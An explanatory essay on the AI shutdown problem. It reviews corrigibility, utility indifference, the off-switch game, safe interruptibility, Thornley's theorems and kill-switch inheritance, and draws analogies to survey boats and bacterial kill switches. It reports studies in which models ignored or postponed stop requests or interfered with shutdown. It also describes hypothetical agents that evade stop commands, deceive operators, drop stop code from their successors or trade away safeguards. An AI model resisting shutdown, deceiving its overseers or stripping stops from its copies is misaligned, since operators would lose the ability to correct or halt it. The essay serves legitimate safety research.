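Re-verifying a whole system after each change has taken a lot of work. The proofs for seL4, the kernel from DARPA's helicopter tests, are about 165,000 lines long, or roughly 19 lines for each line of C code. Donaldson reports that adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of re-verification. Small edits can also make verification fail when tools search for proofs automatically. At Amazon Web Services, code that had passed verification has failed it after minor, seemingly unrelated changes, which delayed releases on one project.

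AI is quickly reducing this work. Codex worked for 59.3 active hours on the garbage collector's proofs, guided by 415 prompts from a human expert. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a model that writes complete proofs for seL4, partly to reduce the work of updating them as the kernel changes. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found that the best models could prove most individual functions correct once someone had specified them well, but found no evidence that they could break a whole project's goal down into the right specifications. Models have improved a lot since then. Donaldson now expects that AI may update proofs largely automatically as code changes, but warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

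People must still check that each theorem is the right one. If the survey boat gets 365 patches a year and each review takes an hour, the reviews take 365 hours a year, even if the proofs take no time. If the stop is isolated instead, engineers prove once that the navigation software cannot reach it, and repeat the work only when they change the stop or the permissions around it. If that takes 200 hours every five years, it averages 40 hours a year. These figures are invented, and isolation can require extra hardware. Ten thousand boats with the same software can share one review, but each needs its own sealed box unless the stop can run in a protected part of the main computer.

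Isolation also does not keep the boat from drifting onto the rocks if a patch has let it survey too close to a breakwater. Engineers could prove that each new version of the navigation software keeps the boat far enough away, but they would have to verify much of that software. Or they could have the box take over before the boat gets too close, using its own sensors and a map of the rocks. This would require no proof about the navigation software, but the boat could no longer survey the water beside the breakwater.

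## Systems with a reason to avoid being stopped

The chart download that deleted the survey boat's key file disabled the stop by accident. A system that chooses actions or changes its own software to score well on a goal can also disable a stop because being stopped would interfere with that goal.

Suppose the survey boat has no lease and plans each day's route by estimating how much seabed it will map. A route through open water would cover 8 square kilometres, but there is a 20% chance that the operator will stop the boat halfway, so the expected coverage is 7.2. A route behind the headlands would cover 7.5, and no stop command can reach the boat there. The software picks the headlands because 7.5 is more than 7.2. It has no wish to survive, and nothing in its code marks stopping as bad. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot on an errand: "you can't fetch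 the coffee if you're dead".

This boat has arranged not to receive stop commands, though it might obey any that reached it. Obeying a stop is therefore different from leaving the stop path alone, which means not tampering with the radio, keys or relay and not steering out of range to avoid commands. A system can do both and still influence whether the operator orders a stop. If the boat reports swimmers as buoys, the operator never orders one, even though the radio and relay work. A system that scores better when stopped has the opposite incentive, to alarm the operator into stopping it.

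### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use that word for an agent's disposition to accept correction. A corrigible agent does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
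4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

On the survey boat, the third habit would have saved the key file, because a corrigible navigation program would have told someone if it noticed that the keys were missing.

Giving an agent points for accepting a stop can still leave it with a reason to avoid being stopped, or give it a reason to seek it. Suppose the boat earns 8 points for a full day's survey and c points for halting properly after a stop command. If c is 4, the boat loses 4 points each time it is stopped, so it would give up as much as 0.8 points to eliminate a 20% chance of a stop. If c is 12, the boat gains by being stopped, and Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do deliberate harm to get someone to press the stop button.

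Setting c at exactly 8 removes both incentives, but only until the value of the day's work changes. Soares and colleagues therefore examine utility indifference, a method that adjusts the payment as circumstances change. Let N be the agent's score for normal work, S its score for shutting down properly, and a the action it is considering. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a compensation of

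f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a],

where E means the expected value. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it does shut down when someone does.

The compensation causes two new problems. One is that the agent will not accept even a tiny loss in its normal work to keep its stop mechanism working. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery will leave out the code that responds to a stop command if including it takes slightly more effort.

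An agent compensated for being stopped can also gain by choosing when it is stopped. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation raises the score after tails to 10 as well. A survey boat scored this way could get a perfect score every season by having itself stopped on foggy days.

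Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button does not solve the problem. The agent would still have a reason to mislead people, and would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition did not cover.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that a later variant, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to stay ready for a stop and to avoid creating systems that ignore one. It still gives the agent no reason to keep the operator properly informed. Carey and Everitt therefore define a related property, shutdown instructability, by what happens between the agent and a particular person. It has three conditions:

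- The agent is obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when the person asks.
- It ensures that the person is vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever, on what they know, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- It is cautious, meaning that a shutdown would not leave people worse off, on average, than some agreed neutral level.

An agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person tells the agent to stop, and it does. The result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and the third condition makes always stopping acceptable.

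Without the third condition, caution, an agent could obey and inform its operator perfectly but make itself so indispensable that nobody dared to stop it. A drone that falls when its motors stop also fails this condition, unless its shutdown includes a landing. Caution therefore largely overlaps with the requirement to choose a safe state.

The definition is easier to test than corrigibility because it concerns behaviour and doesn't require working out what the agent intends. But it permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the benefit outweighs the harm. The definition also assumes constant supervision, which an operator with two hundred boats cannot provide.

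### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a reason a robot would accept being stopped without being compensated for it. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

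| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always chooses correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human than by acting without asking or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

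Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

When the human's error rate e is 0.4, the expected value of deferring falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. More generally, suppose a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half. Deferring is then better only if e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good would defer only to a human who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

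Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But p is the robot's own estimate, and people most need to be able to stop the robot when that estimate is wrong. If faulty retraining raises p to 0.99 when the true figure is 0.6, the robot will override an operator who errs 5% of the time, even though deferring would be worth 5.5 and acting only 2. Even correct learning weakens the incentive to defer, because a system that has watched its operator for years has less left to learn from them.

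### Learning from interruptions

Unlike the boat that hid behind headlands, which planned in advance, a system that learns by trial and error can come to avoid being stopped without making any plan. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it receives nothing. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners want the boxes brought in.

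Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it ends up behaving as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in its learning rule. After each step, the agent updates its estimate Q of how much an action is worth, using the reward r it has just received and a discounted value for the next situation s′. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update towards different targets:

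- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over every action available next.
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to halt, Sarsa treats the halt as the robot's next action and lowers its estimate of the value of the actions that led to it. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken, so the forced halt doesn't reduce the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

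The proof requires the robot to sometimes carry on after someone presses the stop button, though less and less often, because a robot that was always interrupted in some situation might never explore what comes after it. Under one schedule that meets this requirement, the robot ignores a press with probability 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, which is 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Those failure rates would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. Engineers can make the stop work every time, but this proof then no longer guarantees that the robot learns its task without bias.

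An agent that acts as though it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled stops, such as an hour every night, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should then put its work in order beforehand. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are sufficient for safe interruptibility when agents learn from the whole group's actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

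### Thornley's theorems

Each of these proposals removes one incentive and leaves another. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that help explain why. They concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it.

Under **the first theorem**, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably choose to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably choose to cause a press. Suppose the survey boat values an unpressed button at 10 and a pressed one at 4, and the chance of a press is 10% if it interferes, 30% if it does nothing and 90% if it provokes the operator. The three choices have expected values of 9.4, 8.2 and 4.6, so it would interfere. Thornley's proof relies on six conditions that are weaker than assigning such scores. For example, the agent must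 look at least one step ahead, rank options consistently and favour better chances of a preferred outcome. It must also have no objection to interfering with the button as such.

The second theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to have no preference about the button. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in a short or long run, and prefers more facts to fewer for either length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare every pair and its rankings are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either stopping early or continuing.

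The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. Under the theorem's conditions, such an agent may also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the shutdown button, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

The theorems are mainly useful in practice as a checklist, because an agent that is guaranteed to leave the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button would violate one. Thornley doubts that this is enough, since the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference seen in training, or might meet an opportunity valuable enough to outweigh its dislike.

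Another option is to build an agent that can't compare every pair of outcomes. A person may have no preference between becoming a teacher and becoming a sailor, and still have none if the teaching job pays ten pounds more. An agent that lacked a preference between long and short runs in the same way could still want more facts within a run of any given length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents in small grid worlds to behave in nearly this way. The agents collected coins efficiently however long the run was, and chose between lengths more or less at random.

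Thorstad objects that this carries a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If a short run yields one coin and a long run a hundred, an agent that chooses each half the time averages about 50 coins, when it could have had a hundred every time. An agent's owner would often want it to extend a run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss.

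### Shutdown as the goal

If an agent with a preference about shutdown will try either to prevent it or to cause it, a designer could build an agent that tries to cause it, and try to make that harmless. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work while it cannot bring that about. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had made a similar proposal, in which the agent's goal works as a tripwire. If the system becomes able to escape human control, it uses that ability to shut itself down.

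Conitzer's design puts one sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, inside another. The AI system works in the inner sandbox, and a simple, fast shutdown button lies just outside it. Designers make the inner sandbox only strong enough to hold a system whose abilities don't worry them, and the outer one as strong as they can. If they fear unrestricted internet access, for example, they can set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit and tell the system about it. The system would then have a quick way to reach its goal as soon as it gained that access.

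The system would help trigger this tripwire, whereas tripwires usually have to catch a system that may be trying to avoid them. It also doesn't depend on a person noticing the danger, and designers can add it to other safety measures. In the best case, a dangerous system switches itself off before it does anything else.

But the design works only if, for every dangerous ability a system might have, reaching the button is easier than using that ability. A system that could manipulate people but not leave the inner sandbox might manipulate them into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection to shutdown-seeking agents in general, though Goldstein and Robinson consider it less serious than it looks. A system might also shut down destructively, or first make large changes to the world to be sure of succeeding. Conitzer also worries that after an unexpected shutdown, people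 may just strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. If the system runs well for years, they may come to depend on it before it escapes.

That last danger would be serious for machines that people rely on. An autopilot that reaches its goal at 10,000 metres causes a crash, while a boat that anchors itself permanently causes only a false stop.

### Whether the problem is framed correctly

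Thorstad questions whether these arguments show that dangerous AI systems would be hard to stop. The paper focuses on the narrower problem of designing agents that accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. It also drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown before a catastrophe.

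Thorstad argues that a system usually has several goals, and some may count against resisting shutdown. Staying switched on helps a system fetch coffee, but if it also gives weight to what people want, it has a reason not to resist. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a well-known argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, on the grounds that what would happen under most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

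Thorstad replies to Thornley that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that prefers to keep running might prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to respect the request itself.

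This is a good answer to anyone who treats the theorems as proof that capable agents will resist shutdown. The theorems show what follows from certain preferences, and a designer may be able to create different ones. But the answer relies on the agent's regard for people's wishes, which a bad update may have damaged. It also shares the weakness of the off-switch game, because an overconfident agent will treat the request as a mistake. Thorstad argues that an imperfect agent need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may be right about extinction, but a much smaller error could kill a swimmer in front of the survey boat.

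The disagreement depends partly on how well good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Thorstad criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar for assuming that training leaves an agent's goals completely unconstrained in situations it has not encountered. Present models generalise better than that, since one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that some simplified agents do not start avoiding shutdown after a small change of setting. The exception is "playing dead", in which the change creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave.

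### What AI agents do when someone asks them to stop

Experiments can measure how often current models stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, cut each one off at a random point and inserted a request to stop. They then gave the recording to a model and observed what it did next. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask a separate program to check the request's signature. Simply continuing the task also counted as failing to stop.

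The study tested seven models on 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 are standard tests of coding agents, and SWE-chat contains real developers' sessions. Six wordings of the request, each tried at ten positions, gave 63,000 tests in total. Models did worst on Terminal-Bench 2, where they failed to stop in 3.6% of the tests. The failure rate was 1.4% in the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% in the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

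Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures, in which the request arrived as plain text. In another, they planted fake stop requests in files that the agent read during its work, where the correct response was to ignore them. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
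|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models could not check who sent a stop request, those that obeyed more of the genuine requests mostly obeyed more of the fake ones too. Gemini obeyed almost all the genuine requests and most of the fakes, while Qwen ignored every fake but also nearly half the genuine requests. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore reasonable suspicion that a request was fake. The comparison with the signed tests is not exact, because the tests without signatures used one position per request instead of ten.

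Authentication did not remove every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. Kimi verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. When a message warned that its computing budget was nearly used up and ordered it to stop, Kimi treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Across the three collections, between 12% and 26% of failures came with a statement that the task took priority. These are the models' own explanations, which may not be the real causes.

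Many models kept working when told to stop, without refusing or asking for a delay. These cases made up 77% of failures in the tests without signatures. A monitor that checked only for refusals would have missed them.

Four models stopped in all 3,000 of their tests on SWE-chat. That is just over the 2,995 successes that would meet the rocket ranges' reliability standard, but the tests were not independent, since they came from only 50 sessions. Each test also ended once the model had decided whether to stop, so the tests did not show that a running program had shut down. Biyani and colleagues add that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop would get a perfect score.

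Contrived experiments have produced much higher rates. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and went on to the next problem. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

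Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer still, and the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the experiment as strong evidence that models resist when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. But if a model running a real machine carries on after an unclear request, the machine still fails to stop. The contrived tests show that capable models can work against a shutdown when a task gives them a reason to, and ShutdownMod shows they seldom ignore a clear, signed request during ordinary coding. Neither measures how often an agent would interfere with shutdown on its own initiative before anyone asked it to stop.

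### What an agent's goals add to an external stop

Even the better rates are too high for an emergency stop. If the navigation program ignored 3.6% of stop commands, or about one in 28, the survey boat would still need its sealed box. But the box and the program's disposition to accept stops fail for different reasons. The box fails when its battery dies, its relay welds shut or other software rewrites it through a hidden route. The disposition fails when someone specifies the wrong goal, the system becomes too sure of its own judgement or retraining changes its behaviour. If the box missed one stop in a thousand and the two failed independently, both would fail on about one stop in 28,000.

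The program's goals and the box may not fail independently. If one possible software change in a thousand would open a route around the box, a program that tried ten thousand changes at random would almost certainly find one. If being stopped lowered its score, the program would tend to keep that change, because it would look like an improvement. Good goals therefore protect the box by removing the reason to select such changes, though the box is still needed to protect people if the goals turn out to be wrong.

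If the motor cuts out a minute after the last lease renewal, the route behind the headlands loses its advantage. But someone on shore decides whether to renew the lease, so the boat can still gain by making its reports more reassuring. As in a stop drill, the operator needs some information that doesn't come from the navigation software.

Software that accepts a stop can also make the stop safer. If the box gives the navigation program 20 seconds before cutting the motor, a cooperative program will use that time to reach the safest state it can.

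## Whether the stop passes to modified versions and copies

Suppose the survey boat's navigation program halts whenever the operator orders it to. The program then writes and installs a faster version of itself, leaving out the code that handles stop commands to save memory. The new version does not respond to the operator's stop commands, even though the original followed every one it received.

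A successor is a modified version, copy or sub-agent that a system produces. A stop has inheritance if the same authority can stop every successor, including the successors of successors. Suppose an autonomous boat's navigation program starts a second program on a server ashore, and the second takes stop orders only from the first. The stop lacks inheritance, because nobody can halt the second program once the first has halted. Even when a stop has inheritance, the order may not reach every successor. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) points out that when someone shuts down the original agent, its sub-agents may not get the message.

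A hardware stop can work on later versions without any help from the software. The sealed box cuts the motor whichever version is steering the boat. It can't stop a copy on another machine, so either that machine needs its own stop or the copy has to carry one in its code.

### Obedient systems that build disobedient ones

In their work on corrigibility, Soares and colleagues separately require that an agent's goals lead it to build sub-agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands. This requirement has to be separate because the compensated agent in the heavy-machinery example obeys the button itself but leaves the stop code out of what it builds.

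An agent might gain 0.01 points in normal work by leaving the stop code out of a successor, but lose 1,000 points under its shutdown goals if someone presses the button. The compensation equals the agent's expected score in normal work minus its expected score under the shutdown goals, so leaving the code out raises the compensation by 1,000.01 points. After a press, that increase offsets the 1,000-point loss and leaves the agent 0.01 points ahead, the same gain it gets if nobody presses the button. The agent therefore leaves the code out.

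Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced the problem in a simulated car factory. The agent that runs the factory earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can lobby people to press the button earlier or later. It can also build a second petrol line run by a sub-agent. One kind of sub-agent stops when the main agent signals it, and the other never stops. Both kinds cost the same.

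| Agent | Lobbies to delay the button? | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Yes | Stoppable |
| Full compensation | No | Either kind |
| 90% of full compensation | A little | Stoppable |
| Full compensation plus a penalty | No | Stoppable |

The agent without compensation builds a stoppable line because it would keep losing points after the press if the line could not be stopped. Full compensation removes its incentive to lobby, but also its incentive to build a stoppable line. The penalty in the last row restores the second incentive by deducting 10,000 points whenever the factory reaches a state in which an agent with the after-press goals could no longer do reasonably well.

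Holtman describes a gap in the penalty. If the sub-agent makes petrol engines instead of whole cars, an engine line that never stops incurs no penalty, because the goals count only finished cars, so none of the four agents has a reason to make that line stoppable. A rule against every unstoppable sub-agent would need to define "sub-agent" and "stopped" without loopholes. For example, if the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars, it could stop paying, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club.

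Holtman expects capable agents to keep some control over their sub-agents anyway, because plans change and a sub-agent that can be redirected is more useful. That is plausible, but the operator needs control over the sub-agents too.

Designers also can't simply tell an agent to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They leave open how much effort would be right.

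### Condition S4

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates the inheritance requirement as condition S4, "corrigible progeny". The agent has five goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failure at a higher-priority goal. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible within a fixed number of rounds. The limit allows for errors in the agent's learned goals and in its planning.

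The proof defines creating a sub-agent as an action that copies the parent's five goals into it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent would choose to pass them on, which is the hardest part of the problem. Designers could build the copying into the tool that the agent uses to start other programs, but an agent that can write and run code may have other ways to start them.

The theorem also applies only to very short-sighted agents. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, and the gaps between the weights must be too large for those rewards to outweigh. With the weights in their required order, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The upper limit on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round. If it is one in a million for a single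 round, it exceeds 1 by the eighth and no longer rules anything out.

An attacker could also overwrite a successor's goals. Nayebi proves in the longer version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the conditions. The proof is similar to that of Rice's theorem. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a successor could pass that check and break the conditions one step later.

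### Which goals survive self-modification

An agent that chooses its own changes may have reasons to keep some parts of itself and drop others. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that choose both an action and their own next program at every step. How such an agent changes itself depends on how it scores that choice.

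Some agents judge future outcomes by the goals they will have at that time. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its score permanently to the maximum. It does so, and from then on needs only to prevent anyone from changing the score back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop. Other agents do not foresee that changing their program will alter their later behaviour. They are indifferent to such changes, so they may damage themselves by accident.

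An agent does better if it predicts the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. It scores an action a together with a new program m′ as

Q(a, m′) = E[u + γV(m′)],

where u is the immediate score under its present goals and V(m′) is the value, also under its present goals, of everything m′ will go on to do. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best program by this measure, every program it later switches to will also act in the best way for the original goals. The chess agent would leave its score alone, because a version that was always satisfied would play worse chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for agents that change themselves only for a definite gain. The later theorem doesn't need that restriction.

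This protects a stop only if the goals already include it. If the boat's only goal is to map as much seabed as possible, a version that maps 1% more but drops the code for handling stop commands is an improvement by that measure. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an AI whose goals include suspending itself when someone presses the button should be expected to write a suspend function if its code lacks one, and to preserve the behaviour in its successors.

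The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change will do, which is rarely true of a large program. It covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later version might behave badly if a fault put it in any other situation. The agent also preserves mistaken goals just as it preserves good ones, and Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist designers who try to correct its goals.

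An agent may also remove a safeguard if the bribe is large enough. In another of Holtman's simulations, a visitor called the Bribal Cat offers the factory agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation for the button. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button. A penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its goals raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. However, too high a penalty would lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its goals from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, since an attacker could get two cars by threatening to change its goals, even if the threat was not very credible.

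### How losses add up

If each change preserves the stop with probability 0.999, as in the earlier example of nightly patches, the chance that it survives 1,000 changes is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A system has a 99% chance of keeping its stop through 1,000 changes if each change carries a risk of about one in 100,000 of losing it. This assumes that nobody tests or repairs the stop along the way and that no update gate screens the changes.

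Copies multiply the risk too. If copying a program loses the stop one time in a million, then 100 million copies of a sound original will include about

100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100

that cannot be stopped. This assumes that every copy comes straight from the original. If each program instead splits into two new copies, as bacteria do, it takes 27 rounds to pass 100 million. Each copy is then the product of 27 successive copyings, so about 2,700 in every 100 million lack the stop. Making every copy from one checked original is therefore much safer than copying copies.

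Selection makes the losses grow faster. Suppose the stop uses some processor time, so that versions without it do more work and their owners copy them more often. If they multiply faster by a fraction s in each round, the ratio of unstoppable to stoppable versions after n rounds is

r(1 + s)ⁿ,

where r is the ratio at the start. From one in a million, an advantage of 1% per round gives the unstoppable versions a majority after about 1,400 rounds, and an advantage of 10% does so after 145. With no advantage, the ratio would rise only as fast as new losses occurred.

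Using the stop selects most strongly for copies that lack a working one. If an operator sends the stop command to all 100 million copies, the 100 without a working stop keep running. If those double every day, there will be 100 million again in about twenty days, and none of them can be stopped this way.

### Kill switches in bacteria

Biologists have measured the loss of a stop mechanism in living cells. A genetic kill switch is a set of genes that kills a microbe in response to a chosen signal, so that an engineered strain does not persist in a patient or spread in the wild. *Genetically stable kill-switch using “demon and angel” expression construct of essential genes* explains why such switches tend to disappear. They harm cells even when switched off, because the cells still make small amounts of the toxic product. Mutants with a broken switch therefore have an advantage and come to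 dominate.

Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, built a kill switch into a probiotic strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. When the bacteria encounter a particular chemical, they make the enzyme Cas9 and guide molecules that direct it to cut the cell's own DNA. With the better early designs, between one cell in 10,000 and one in 100,000 survived. An hour later the switch appeared less effective, probably because survivors with broken switches were already multiplying. Most of the failed switches had mutations in the DNA that produces Cas9.

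The researchers then strengthened the weak points one at a time:

1. They put four copies of the Cas9 gene into the bacterium's main DNA, which cut survival to a tenth of its earlier level. The guides then became the commonest point of failure.
2. They added a second guide that cuts elsewhere. At first this killed many cells without the chemical, which was a false stop. After adjustment, fewer than one cell in 400 million survived, against a US guideline of one in 100 million.
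3. The guides sat on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a cell can lose when it divides. The researchers moved a gene that the cell needs to live onto the plasmid, so any cell that lost the guides would die.

With a third guide and more tuning, the switch still killed efficiently after 28 days of growth, or 224 generations, although a few cells with broken switches had appeared after 14 days.

The kill switch lasted much less well in mice, even though the researchers had removed several genes that raise the mutation rate when DNA is damaged. A day after the mice began drinking the chemical, the number of bacteria in their droppings had fallen about ten-thousandfold, but by 72 hours it had almost recovered, and every sample tested had lost the switch. The researchers then gave other mice the same strain along with an equal dose of a nearly identical one without a kill switch. In these mice,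 the strain with the switch became undetectable in the droppings within 48 hours, apparently because the other strain left the few survivors no room to regrow. The method suits cases where the other strain can be allowed to remain.

Duplicate switches can also fail together. *Biocontainment efficacy redefined* (Bisson, 2025) discusses experiments in which Lamb and colleagues put one or several copies of a kill switch into yeast. Several copies made escape rarer but did not prevent it. In some cells, a mutation broke one copy, and the cell's own DNA exchange then replaced a working copy with the broken one. An industrial yeast also escaped more often than a laboratory strain, so testing only the laboratory strain would have underestimated the industrial yeast's escape rate.

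Bisson doubts that zero escape is attainable. Lamb and colleagues question the one-in-100-million guideline because the number of escapes depends on how long the experimenter watches. Laboratories also measure escape in different ways, which makes designs harder to compare, according to *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae*.

None of these rates applies to software. A computer can copy a file exactly and check the copy's fingerprint against the original's, so accidental loss of the stop during copying can be far rarer than loss by mutation. But bacteria mutate at random, whereas a program that edits itself can search for a way around a stop that lowers its score, and can change several parts of the stop at once. Selection still applies, because when someone uses the stop, only copies without a working one keep running.

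Tying the stop to something the system needs might also work in software. A designer could encrypt the navigation program and keep the key inside the stop module, so a version without the module could not start. But unlike a bacterium, the program could save an unencrypted copy of itself while running.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a theoretical design that could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would improve its expected score. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a coding agent that uses tests instead of proofs. It edits its own Python program, including its tools and the way it organises its work. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and versions that still function are added to an archive from which later versions are built. Over 80 rounds, the best score on tasks from SWE-bench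 rose from 20% to 50%.

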